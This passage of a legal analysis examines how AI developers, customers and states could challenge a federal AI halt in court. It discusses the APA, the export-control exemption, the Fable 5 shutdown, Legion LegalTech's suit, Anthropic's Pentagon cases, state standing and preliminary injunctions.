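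*Franklin* still allows claims that a president has violated the Constitution. Plaintiffs usually bring them against the officials who carry out the president's order. In April 1952 President Truman told his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The steel companies sued Sawyer, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against him 55 days after the order. AI developers could sue the current Commerce Secretary in the same way.

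Once an agency issues a rule to carry out the president's order, a court can usually vacate the rule. The order would remain, and the president could tell another department to do the same thing.

Judges disagree about whether the APA applies when an agency exercises a power that belongs to the president. For decades, presidents let the State Department grant permits for pipelines that cross the border. In 2009 a judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed an APA challenge to the permit for the original Keystone oil pipeline, reasoning that the department had acted in the president's place. In 2017 a judge in Montana let a similar challenge to the Keystone XL permit go ahead and blocked construction the next year.

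The argument for exempting these decisions is that a president should not lose his protection from the APA by delegating routine work. The opposing argument is that the Court in *Franklin* was concerned about judges supervising the president personally, and a department with its own staff and procedures is plainly an agency. The second argument seems better, because presidents delegate so much that accepting the first could exempt a large part of the government. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit also doubted that basing a regulation on an executive order would shield it from APA review.

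In March 2019 President Trump revoked the State Department's permit for the Keystone XL pipeline and signed a new one himself. The Ninth Circuit then dissolved the Montana judge's injunction because the original permit no longer existed. If a department were losing an APA case over an AI halt, the president could try to replace the department's order with his own, if he had the power to impose the halt himself.

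One likely source of that power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The president delegates these powers, and in 2020 Commerce used them to restrict the video app TikTok. Judge Carl Nichols, who later ruled in the Empire Wind case, blocked the restrictions under the APA. His ruling is encouraging for developers, but it does not bind other judges.

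### The exemption for export controls

Commerce based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on export-control law, where a statute excludes much of the APA whether or not *Franklin* applies. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, functions exercised under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. These include Sections 705 and 706, so a court cannot use the APA to stay or vacate an export control. Commerce also has no general duty under the APA to seek public comment on export controls.

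A lab could argue that an order the act does not authorise is not a function exercised "under" it, so the APA applies. That argument would leave the exemption with very little effect, since almost every challenger says that Commerce went beyond the act.

Litigation over files for 3D-printed guns shows how much the exemption can matter. In 2018 the State Department, which then controlled exports of the files under a different statute, wrote a letter allowing their publication online. Several states sued under the APA, and in 2019 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for them in an *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter*. The government then issued two formal rules that moved control of such files to Commerce. Another Seattle judge blocked the State Department's rule, but the Ninth Circuit overturned his injunction in 2021, holding that courts could not review either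 rule under the APA. For the Commerce rule, it relied on the Export Control Reform Act's exemption. An export-control halt issued as a published rule would therefore be no easier to cancel than one imposed through private letters.

Export-control law does not obviously allow a general ban on training inside the United States. It could still disrupt training, because many AI researchers at American labs are foreign nationals. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign employee direct access to model weights probably counts as releasing controlled technology, even if answering a customer's prompt does not. Commerce could therefore make a much better legal argument for barring a lab's foreign researchers from working on a model than the one it had for cutting off Fable 5's users.

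Under IEEPA, the government would not have to argue that using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it, because the Treasury Department has already used the law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA has no general exemption from the APA, and it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers. A government mainly worried about a nationwide court order would have good reason to prefer export-control law.

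### Claims that survive the exemption

Developers can still bring constitutional claims against an export-control order. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar such claims, and § 4821 excludes only the APA. A lab might argue that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, or the Fifth by shutting down its product without giving it a fair chance to respond. Just Security noted that people were speculating in June about whether Commerce had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

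A due process claim is easier to win than a retaliation claim, but it may achieve less. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order that it sell four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not cancel the order. A lab that won a due process claim might get an explanation and a chance to respond while its model stayed offline.

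An ultra vires claim against a halt would allege that the official who ordered it acted entirely outside the power Congress gave. Courts accept such claims only in extreme cases. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it because of alleged forced labour. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow restrictions based on human rights abuses. Because the APA was unavailable, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". The court found no such prohibition and upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction.

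The Supreme Court adopted a similarly strict test in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a challenge to a licence for storing nuclear waste. It said an ultra vires claim is unavailable if the challenger has or had another way to get judicial review. The Court also repeated an older comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

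Like Changji Esquel, FedEx sued Commerce without success. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the company argued that the export rules forced it to stop serving some foreign customers or risk penalties for packages whose contents it could not check. It claimed a due process violation and argued that Commerce had acted ultra vires, or beyond its authority. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against FedEx, and the D.C. Circuit rejected its ultra vires claim in 2022.

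The doubts about the Fable 5 letter would help the lab much less under this test than under the APA. Commerce could argue that giving foreigners access to a model is like handing over the technology, because they can use its answers to train their own models (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive. Commerce's regulations do not treat ordinary compiled software as released to a foreigner in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A judge in an APA case would adopt the better reading of the law, which might well be the lab's. To win an ultra vires case, the lab would have to show that Commerce's reading was plainly impossible and broke a clear prohibition.

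A more promising ultra vires argument is that Commerce skipped a required procedure. The act requires a notice-and-comment period before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Commerce wrote to Anthropic three days after Fable 5's release, without asking for comments on the model. The government could answer that Congress also authorised interim controls, including notices to a single company, and that requiring comments first would defeat their purpose. It is uncertain whether a judge would find the violation clear enough.

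Section 4821 also excludes the provision in which Congress waived the government's sovereign immunity in 1976. That should not stop these claims, because courts generally treat an official who acts unconstitutionally, or without any legal power, as acting outside the government's immunity. A lab could instead disobey the order and, if prosecuted, argue that the order was invalid. Wilful violations of the act carry up to twenty years in prison, so the lab's executives would be unlikely to do so.

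### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A customer brought the only known lawsuit over the Fable 5 shutdown. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the letter. Anthropic, which was still negotiating with officials, did not join the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to a request for comment by pointing to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it.

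Legion is American, but some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied directly to them. Its American staff lost access too. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and that it could not regain the competitive position it was losing.

Legion had a good argument for standing. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. Commerce had restricted Anthropic rather than Legion, so a judge would have asked whether the order caused Legion's loss and whether removing it would restore access. Anthropic had said it shut down the models because of the order, and it clearly wanted to bring them back. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme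 Court let fuel producers challenge rules for carmakers because favouring electric cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. The link between the order and Legion's loss was at least as direct.

The remedy would have been harder to get. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, asked the court to vacate it, and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. The export-control exemption was an obstacle to vacatur. The complaint also argued that the models' outputs were informational materials, which IEEPA protects from restriction. But Commerce had cited the export-control act instead of IEEPA, so the government would have called that protection irrelevant.

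If Legion had won a preliminary injunction, the judge would have had to decide how much of the shutdown to undo. Legion needed access only for itself and its Canadian developers, and Anthropic could presumably have reopened the account of a known business customer. An order barring penalties against Anthropic for serving Legion might therefore have given Legion complete relief while leaving the models off for millions of other users. Legion could have argued that Anthropic would not run a huge model for a single account, but it would have needed evidence, probably from Anthropic.

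The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. It had not responded when The Next Web reported the suit on 24 June, and no later answer is publicly known. Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

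Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit, because a defendant cannot always end a case by stopping the conduct at issue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing after the government removed him from the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. But Legion had its model back and, as a small company, had little to gain from paying lawyers to establish a principle for the industry, so no court decided whether the letter was lawful or whether the APA exemption covered it.

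### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the statute the government chooses can determine which court hears a case. The government stopped its own use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried to make military contractors stop dealing with the company. Anthropic won in one court and lost in another.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, although some would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone doing business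 with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The Pentagon then made two formal designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeals brief. One rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers sensitive military information systems and leaves challengers to sue in a district court. The other rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

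#### The California case

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, seventeen days after it sued. Her final ruling on 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held under the APA that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on commercial dealings.

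The government argued that Judge Lin should not read Hegseth's post literally, because he could not have meant to do something he had no power to do. Lin rejected that argument. She concluded that the post was final agency action because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and threatened the business of contractors who disobeyed. Other judges might treat a social media post announcing an AI halt the same way, although her decision does not bind them.

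Lin could not apply the APA to the president's post, but she could apply it to the agencies that followed his instructions. Section 558 of the APA forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless the law authorises it. Lin found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had violated Section 558. Five more, including Commerce and NASA, won on that claim because the record did not show that their decisions were final. One of these, the Department of Veterans Affairs, had suspended access only until it received further guidance. A cautious agency might carry out an AI halt through temporary pauses to make an APA challenge harder.

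Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim. It argued that the president had no power to order every agency to drop one supplier, but it mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only briefly. Judge Lin cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that exceeding statutory authority is not in itself a constitutional violation. Better briefing might have helped, but Anthropic lost before a judge who thought the government's conduct "illegal and baseless", so similar claims by other developers seem unlikely to succeed.

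Lin decided that Anthropic should get a declaration that the actions were unlawful, vacatur of Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation, and a permanent injunction, with the exact terms to follow in a separate order. She rejected the government's request to send the directive and designation back without vacating them. She distinguished the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai* decision (2026), in which the court found only procedural errors and left the company's designation in force during reconsideration.

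The government objected that Anthropic did not need an injunction as well as vacatur. Lin answered that vacatur would not affect the president's directive or stop agencies from carrying it out again. The injunction did not require the agencies to keep buying from Anthropic, because they could still end their contracts by lawful means. Lin also refused a seven-day pause of the injunction, noting that the government had obeyed her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

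#### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic did much worse in Washington. On 8 April, thirty days after it filed, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case, though they agreed to decide it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

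The court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The court denied both of Anthropic's petitions, so the exclusion stayed in force.

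The statutes' different wording explains part of the split. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers a risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling widens the conduct that can make a contractor a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, so its warning is unsurprising, but the wording gives it some basis. The statutes cannot explain why the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution.

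On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request. He relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. No decision on the request is known as of early December.

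A rule that sends every case to one court favours the government in some ways. A developer cannot look for a more sympathetic judge elsewhere. If the September ruling stands, it will bind later D.C. Circuit panels, so another AI company excluded under the 2018 act would start at a disadvantage. But a win by Anthropic would have cancelled only Anthropic's exclusion. Congress made a similar choice in 2024, when it gave the D.C. Circuit all challenges to the law forcing TikTok's sale. It could do the same in a statute authorising AI halts.

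Because the government used two statutes, Anthropic also had to win twice. Justice Barrett complained that universal injunctions oblige the government to win every case, but when the government imposes overlapping restrictions on a company under separate laws, it is the company that must win every case.

### How the form of a halt limits relief

The table assumes that the challenger wins and does not account for the government's request that the Supreme Court end or restrict universal vacatur. Where the table lists an injunction for the plaintiffs, the order could protect others only if that were necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief or if the judge had certified a class.

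| Form of halt | Main claims available | Widest likely relief |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, before any agency acts | Constitutional and ultra vires claims against the officials who would carry it out | Injunction for the plaintiffs |
| Agency action carrying out a president's order | APA and constitutional claims, though some judges reject APA claims if the agency used the president's own power | Vacatur of the agency's action, plus an injunction for the plaintiffs against repeating it |
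| Rule for the whole industry under a statute with no APA exemption | APA and constitutional claims | Vacatur for every firm |
| Letter to one firm under a statute with no APA exemption | APA and constitutional claims | Vacatur of that letter |
| Rule or letter under the Export Control Reform Act | Constitutional and ultra vires claims | Injunction for the plaintiffs, with no vacatur |
| Pentagon exclusion under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | APA and constitutional claims in a district court | Vacatur of that exclusion, plus an injunction for the firm |
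| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Statutory and constitutional claims in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Cancellation of that firm's exclusion |

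## Suits brought by states

State attorneys general could challenge an AI halt even if every developer preferred to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June 2026. They have lawyers on salary and long experience suing presidents of the other party. *CASA* also left them with the best argument for an injunction that blocks a policy nationwide. But a state must first show that the halt injures the state itself, and the easiest injuries to prove would probably support only a narrow order.

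### An injury of the state's own

In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), Massachusetts challenged a federal programme of grants for the health of mothers and infants. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot sue the federal government on behalf of its citizens, because the federal government already represents them in their relations with it. Lawyers call such a claim *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). The Court applied the rule again in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), where Texas argued that a federal law on the adoption of Native American children discriminated against non-Indian families. The Court held that Texas had no equal protection rights of its own and could not assert the families' rights.

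California therefore could not challenge a halt just because Californians had lost a model they relied on, or because the halt violated a developer's freedom of speech. Missouri and Louisiana made a similar argument in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), after federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The states claimed an interest in hearing what their citizens wrote, but they lost because they could not name particular speakers or topics they had been unable to follow.

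A state can sue over its own financial loss, but two decisions from June 2023 show how direct that loss must be. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, six states challenged a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. MOHELA, a public corporation created by Missouri, serviced federal student loans for a fee. The plan would have left MOHELA with fewer loans to service and cost it about $44 million a year, which the Court treated as Missouri's loss.

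A week earlier, in *United States v. Texas*, Texas and Louisiana had lost a challenge to guidelines on which immigrants to arrest first. They argued that fewer arrests would raise their spending on prisons and social services. Eight justices agreed that the states lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied mainly on the fact that courts have no tradition of ordering the government to arrest more people. That reasoning would not matter in a case about a halt. But he added in a footnote that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that a claim based only on such effects is weaker. The government would certainly quote that footnote.

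The weakest kind of budget claim failed in *Maryland v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2025). Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued after federal agencies dismissed thousands of recently hired employees. The states argued that the agencies owed them advance notice of mass layoffs, and that the sudden dismissals forced them to spend money helping unemployed people. A district judge first blocked the dismissals nationwide, then protected only employees who lived or worked in the states that had sued. A divided Fourth Circuit vacated the injunction because the states lacked standing. The Congressional Research Service counts this ruling among the five cancellations in its table.

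### The citizenship order and state budgets

The states that challenged the citizenship order had a financial loss like the one in *Nebraska*. Washington, Arizona, Illinois and Oregon sued the day after President Trump signed it, and Judge John Coughenour temporarily blocked it two days later. In July 2025, less than a month after *CASA*, the Ninth Circuit upheld his nationwide injunction by a 2–1 vote.

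Judge Ronald Gould wrote for the majority in *Washington v. Trump* that the order would have applied to more than 1,100 babies born each month in the four states (Gould, 2025). Without citizenship, these babies would have been ineligible for Medicaid and other programmes that the federal government helps to fund, so the states would have lost millions of dollars in reimbursements. The states would also have lost the $4 or $5 that the Social Security Administration pays for the birth data behind each new Social Security number. These fees came to between $7,320 and $38,129 a year, tiny sums for a state. Because nobody can recover damages from the federal government for such losses, the court considered them irreparable, whatever their size.

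*CASA* had left open whether the states, unlike the parents, needed a nationwide order to protect themselves. Gould held that they did, because people move between states. A baby born in Idaho might live in Washington State a year later, and Washington would have to determine whether the child was a citizen. Its computers and staff relied on birth certificates and Social Security numbers, which would no longer be enough to establish citizenship. An injunction limited to the four states would therefore have left them with the same costs of rebuilding their systems as no injunction.

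The government suggested a narrower order, under which it would treat affected children who moved to the four states as eligible for benefits. Gould noted that the government had not proposed this to the trial judge, which was reason enough to reject it. He also found that it would not work, because federal law requires the states to check each applicant's actual citizenship, so they would still have needed a new system.

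Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought the states lacked standing, and he did not decide how broad the injunction should be. He considered every predicted cost a guess, since Coughenour had stopped the order before any agency explained how it would apply the order. The agencies might have given the children some other status that kept them eligible, or paid for new computer systems. He also called the lost reimbursements self-inflicted, because Washington had chosen to cover poor children regardless of immigration status. He warned that if a change in who lives in a state gave it standing, states could sue over the annual limit on refugees or the sale of birth control.

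The majority was more persuasive on self-inflicted harm. Missouri's decision to service student loans was also voluntary, and the Supreme Court still let the state sue. Bumatay's point about timing is more useful to a government defending a halt. If a president signed an order telling Commerce to restrict large training runs within 60 days, a state could not yet say which projects the restriction would stop.

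Bumatay also worried that judges would make up for *CASA* by loosening the rules on standing. He wanted courts to apply the "closest scrutiny" when plaintiffs claim that only a sweeping order would help them, since otherwise lawyers could get around *CASA* by drafting their complaints differently.

The First Circuit reached the same result on 3 October 2025 in a suit by eighteen states, the District of Columbia and San Francisco. Chief Judge David Barron wrote the opinion and both other judges joined it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Birthright Citizenship Ban Remains Blocked on Appeal*. His reasoning depends heavily on how badly the government argued its case. The states filed dozens of sworn statements from officials about the cost of a partial injunction, while the government filed no evidence. The trial judge, Leo Sorokin, complained that the government had "never addressed"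 how a narrower order would work or how its agencies could follow one without burdening the states. Sorokin's order and Barron's opinion are appended to the government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Sauer, Harris and colleagues.

Sorokin also noted that an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so officials know how to obey it. A proposal that nobody has worked out cannot meet that standard. Sohoni likewise argues that *CASA* allowed broad relief where it is the only feasible option, so judges have to ask whether a narrower order is workable. Republican-led states had relied on the same idea before. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit kept a nationwide block on President Obama's plan to shield some undocumented parents from deportation, partly because people who qualified could move between states.

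The government asked the Supreme Court to review both rulings, but only on the legality of the citizenship order. It did not ask the justices to consider whether the states could sue or whether their injunction was too broad. The Court then struck down the order in *Barbara*, the class action, which had no state plaintiffs. A state challenging an AI halt could therefore cite two appeals courts on the scope of relief, but it could not say that the Supreme Court had approved either decision.

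Another objection to state standing remains open. The government argued that the states were asserting other people's rights, even if they lost money, because the right to citizenship belonged to the children. Gould replied that the order acted directly on the states by refusing documents they had issued. Justices Alito and Thomas have shown sympathy for the government's argument, though Just Security (2025) doubted that a majority would adopt it. A state suing over a halt could avoid most of this difficulty by claiming that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The objection would be stronger if the state's case depended on a developer's freedom of speech.

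### What a halt would cost a state

A state's strongest injury would be the interruption of its own computing or research. New York has Empire AI, a research consortium launched in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money and a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Its members include the state and city university systems. If federal officials ordered the centre to stop running certain models, New York could show what work had ended and what it had paid for. The federal government might answer that Empire AI is a separate non-profit with private universities among its members. New York could then rely on its public universities' lost computing time, much as Missouri relied on MOHELA.

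California is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the group's report is due by January 2027. A state would struggle to show that it had been injured by a halt's effect on a cluster it had not yet built.

Even an existing cluster may be too small to be affected by the most likely kind of halt. Suppose a university has 1,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Running day and night, they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A ban on larger runs would not affect the university's own training, so the state would have to find another injury. A ban on open-weight models would affect universities, because their researchers routinely download and modify these models.

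Contracts for AI services would support standing almost as well. In 2025 the California State University system bought a version of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Later that year Maryland announced a partnership with Anthropic to use its Claude models in public services, such as helping residents apply for benefits. If a halt switched off such a model, the state would lose a service it was paying for or have to pay to replace it. The loss might not need to be large, since $7,320 a year in lost fees helped four states establish standing.

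The government could argue that the state should use another model. That would be a reasonable argument about how much harm the state suffered, but the state would still bear the cost of switching. The government could also draw on Bumatay's reasoning to object that nobody forced the state to build its benefits system around one company's product. Under *Nebraska*, this is a poor argument against standing, but it might still persuade a judge who is weighing a few weeks of inconvenience against a claimed threat to national security.

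A state's contract for an AI model supports a much weaker claim if the halt stops only new training, because the state can keep using the model it has. It would have to show that it needed the next model soon, and few government departments could credibly say that.

Lost tax revenue could involve far more money but is harder to trace to the halt. In *Wyoming v. Oklahoma* (1992), Wyoming could sue over an Oklahoma law favouring local coal because the law reduced Wyoming's revenue from a specific tax on mining. Courts are much less receptive when a state claims that a policy slowed its economy and so reduced its overall tax receipts. A state that taxes data centres' electricity use might be able to make the same argument as Wyoming. California's biggest loss would probably be income tax on AI company employees' pay and shares, but that revenue also depends on share prices, hiring and many other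 factors. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which reduces the revenue they could lose.

Lost jobs would be a state's weakest ground for standing. The jobs belong to citizens, so *Mellon* bars the most natural claim, a suit on their behalf. The state could point to the cost of unemployment benefits and retraining, but the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar claim in the Maryland case. A judge in another circuit might be more receptive, although the footnote in *United States v. Texas* would still weigh against the state.

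### How much of the halt a court would lift

The citizenship rulings do not apply directly to AI, even though developers train a model in one state and people use it in all of them. Washington State needed a nationwide order because people whose citizenship was disputed moved across its borders, and the state had to deal with the consequences. A company in Ohio that cannot use Claude does not place a similar burden on Maryland, so Maryland's injury ends once Maryland can use Claude again.

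A judge could also write the narrower order in a sentence or two. It would forbid officials from penalising Anthropic, or the companies that host its models, for serving Maryland's agencies. Anthropic could presumably identify those agencies' accounts. In the citizenship cases the government never explained how a narrower order would work, but here its lawyers could give the judge a draft.

A state might reply, as Legion could have, that no developer would run a large model for one customer. That argument would carry some weight if only Vermont had sued. But states usually sue together, and eighteen states with their universities would be a very large customer. The more states join, the more plausible it is that the developer could serve them alone, which weakens their case for lifting the halt for everyone else.

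The breadth of relief would depend on which injury the state proved.

| Injury | Narrowest order that might cure it |
|---|---|
| State computing or university research stopped | Officials leave those projects and their suppliers alone |
| AI service withdrawn from state agencies | The developer may serve those agencies |
| A particular tax brings in less money | Companies may resume the activity that the state taxes |
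| State spends more on people who lost their jobs | Probably none, because the state would struggle to show standing |

Lost tax revenue is an unusual basis for a suit because it is a weak ground for standing but could support a broad remedy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. If California proved that a halt on training was directly reducing a state tax paid by those companies, curing the loss could mean letting all four train and sell their models, including to customers in states that had not sued. Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in Washington State, might stay bound unless their own state sued or they also paid the Californian tax. A judge would surely notice that California was using its tax claim to get relief it could not get by suing on its companies' behalf. California would need very strong accounting evidence of the lost revenue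 to win such an order.

Losing access to open-weight models again comes closest to the indivisible injuries in *CASA*, because restoring a public download for one state university would restore it for everyone. The government could still propose that the developer send the university a private copy. That might be enough for a researcher who wants to run the model, but it would not help one whose project depends on outsiders downloading and testing a modified version.

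### State suits against earlier freezes

States have already challenged three federal freezes on whole industries other than AI. Each stopped officials from issuing approvals that companies needed, as a licensing halt on AI might.

| Freeze | Plaintiffs | Time from start of freeze to first relief | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New oil and gas leases on federal land and waters, January 2021 | Louisiana and 12 other states | About 5 months | Nationwide preliminary injunction, later replaced by an injunction for the 13 states |
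| New approvals for gas exports to countries without a free trade agreement, January 2024 | Louisiana and 15 other states | About 5 months | Section 705 stay of the whole freeze |
| Federal approvals for wind projects, January 2025 | New York, 16 other states and the District of Columbia | Nearly 11 months | Vacatur of the whole freeze |

The oil case, *Louisiana v. Biden*, rested on an unusually direct loss, because states receive a share of the money that companies pay for federal leases. Louisiana spends much of its share on restoring its coast. Judge Terry Doughty blocked the freeze nationwide in June 2021. In August 2022 the Fifth Circuit vacated his injunction because it could not tell exactly what conduct he had forbidden. The next day Doughty issued a permanent injunction, but only for the thirteen states. By then Congress had passed a law requiring several of the postponed lease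 sales. The requirement that an injunction be specific, which undid Doughty's first order, later helped the states before Sorokin.

His second injunction protected leasing in particular places, so an oil company that had never sued could benefit if the land it wanted was in Louisiana. A similar order against a training halt might forbid officials to enforce it in Texas. Any developer could then train at a data centre there, including OpenAI at its large site in Abilene. Texas would first have to show that the halt injured the state itself, and that only an order covering private data centres would cure the injury. Both points were easier to show for federal leases, because the state received a share of the payment from each one.

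The gas case, also called *Louisiana v. Biden*, produced a broader order much more simply. In July 2024 Judge James Cain stayed the Energy Department's entire freeze under Section 705 of the APA. The stay did not require the department to approve anything, and by the end of the summer the department had granted only one new export approval of the kind it had frozen. The Biden administration appealed, and President Trump ended the freeze in January 2025. A lab that needed a licence for each new model might likewise win a ruling that officials must consider its application, but still have to wait for their decision.

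In the wind case, *New York v. Trump*, states challenged a freeze on approvals of wind projects, which a presidential memorandum had ordered pending a review. The states said the freeze threatened their investments, tax revenue and plans for electricity supply. On 8 December 2025 Judge Patti Saris in Massachusetts held that the agencies had acted unlawfully by implementing the freeze, and vacated it. Her ruling helped wind developers everywhere, including in states that supported the president's policy. It did not prevent the Interior Department from separately suspending five offshore wind leases two weeks later.

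All three cases moved slowly compared with the wind farm suits or the nineteen-day Fable 5 shutdown, partly because each group of states waited about two months or more before suing. Washington and its partners got a temporary order against the citizenship policy within three days, so a state that prepared early could move much faster. It would help if the state had already listed which models its agencies use and what harm losing each would cause.

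Most nationwide injunctions since *CASA* have still gone to plaintiffs other than states. The Congressional Research Service found state plaintiffs in seven of the 34 cases before the ruling (21%) and in three of the 16 in the following year (19%). Two of those three concerned the same executive order on elections. Among the earlier injunctions, those won by states lasted somewhat better. Four of the seven were still in force a year after *CASA*, compared with ten of the 27 won by other plaintiffs, but with so few state cases, one different result would change the states' figure considerably. The count also omits victories won without an injunction, such as the one over the wind freeze.

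The two broadest surviving orders against the freezes, in the gas and wind cases, both relied on the APA. A state could not bring an APA claim if the government based an AI halt on the Export Control Reform Act. It would then be in a weaker position than a developer, because the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state has no due process rights of its own, and *Mellon* prevents it from asserting its citizens' rights. The state might find another constitutional argument, but its main claim would probably be that Commerce had acted ultra vires. Changji Esquel, FedEx and Anthropic all lost such claims.

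## Temporary relief when the government pleads catastrophic risk

In any lawsuit over an AI halt, the first few weeks will probably matter more than the final judgment. Training stops on the day the halt takes effect, and the employers who defeated the noncompete ban waited 119 days for a final judgment, even though their case moved unusually fast. A challenger would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, and the government would answer that no later ruling can repair the damage if the judge is wrong about the danger.

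### The test for a preliminary injunction

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups claimed that the Navy's sonar exercises off southern California harmed whales and dolphins, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. A district judge allowed the exercises under six restrictions. The Navy objected to two, which required it to shut down sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce power in certain water conditions. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, lifted both.

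Under *Winter*, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm, which Chief Justice Roberts called too lenient. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let a very strong legal case make up for weaker proof of harm.

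How easily a lab can show that it will probably win depends on which claims it can bring. If the APA covers the halt, the lab needs a judge to prefer its reading of the law. If the halt rests on export-control law, the lab may need an ultra vires claim, which courts rarely accept.

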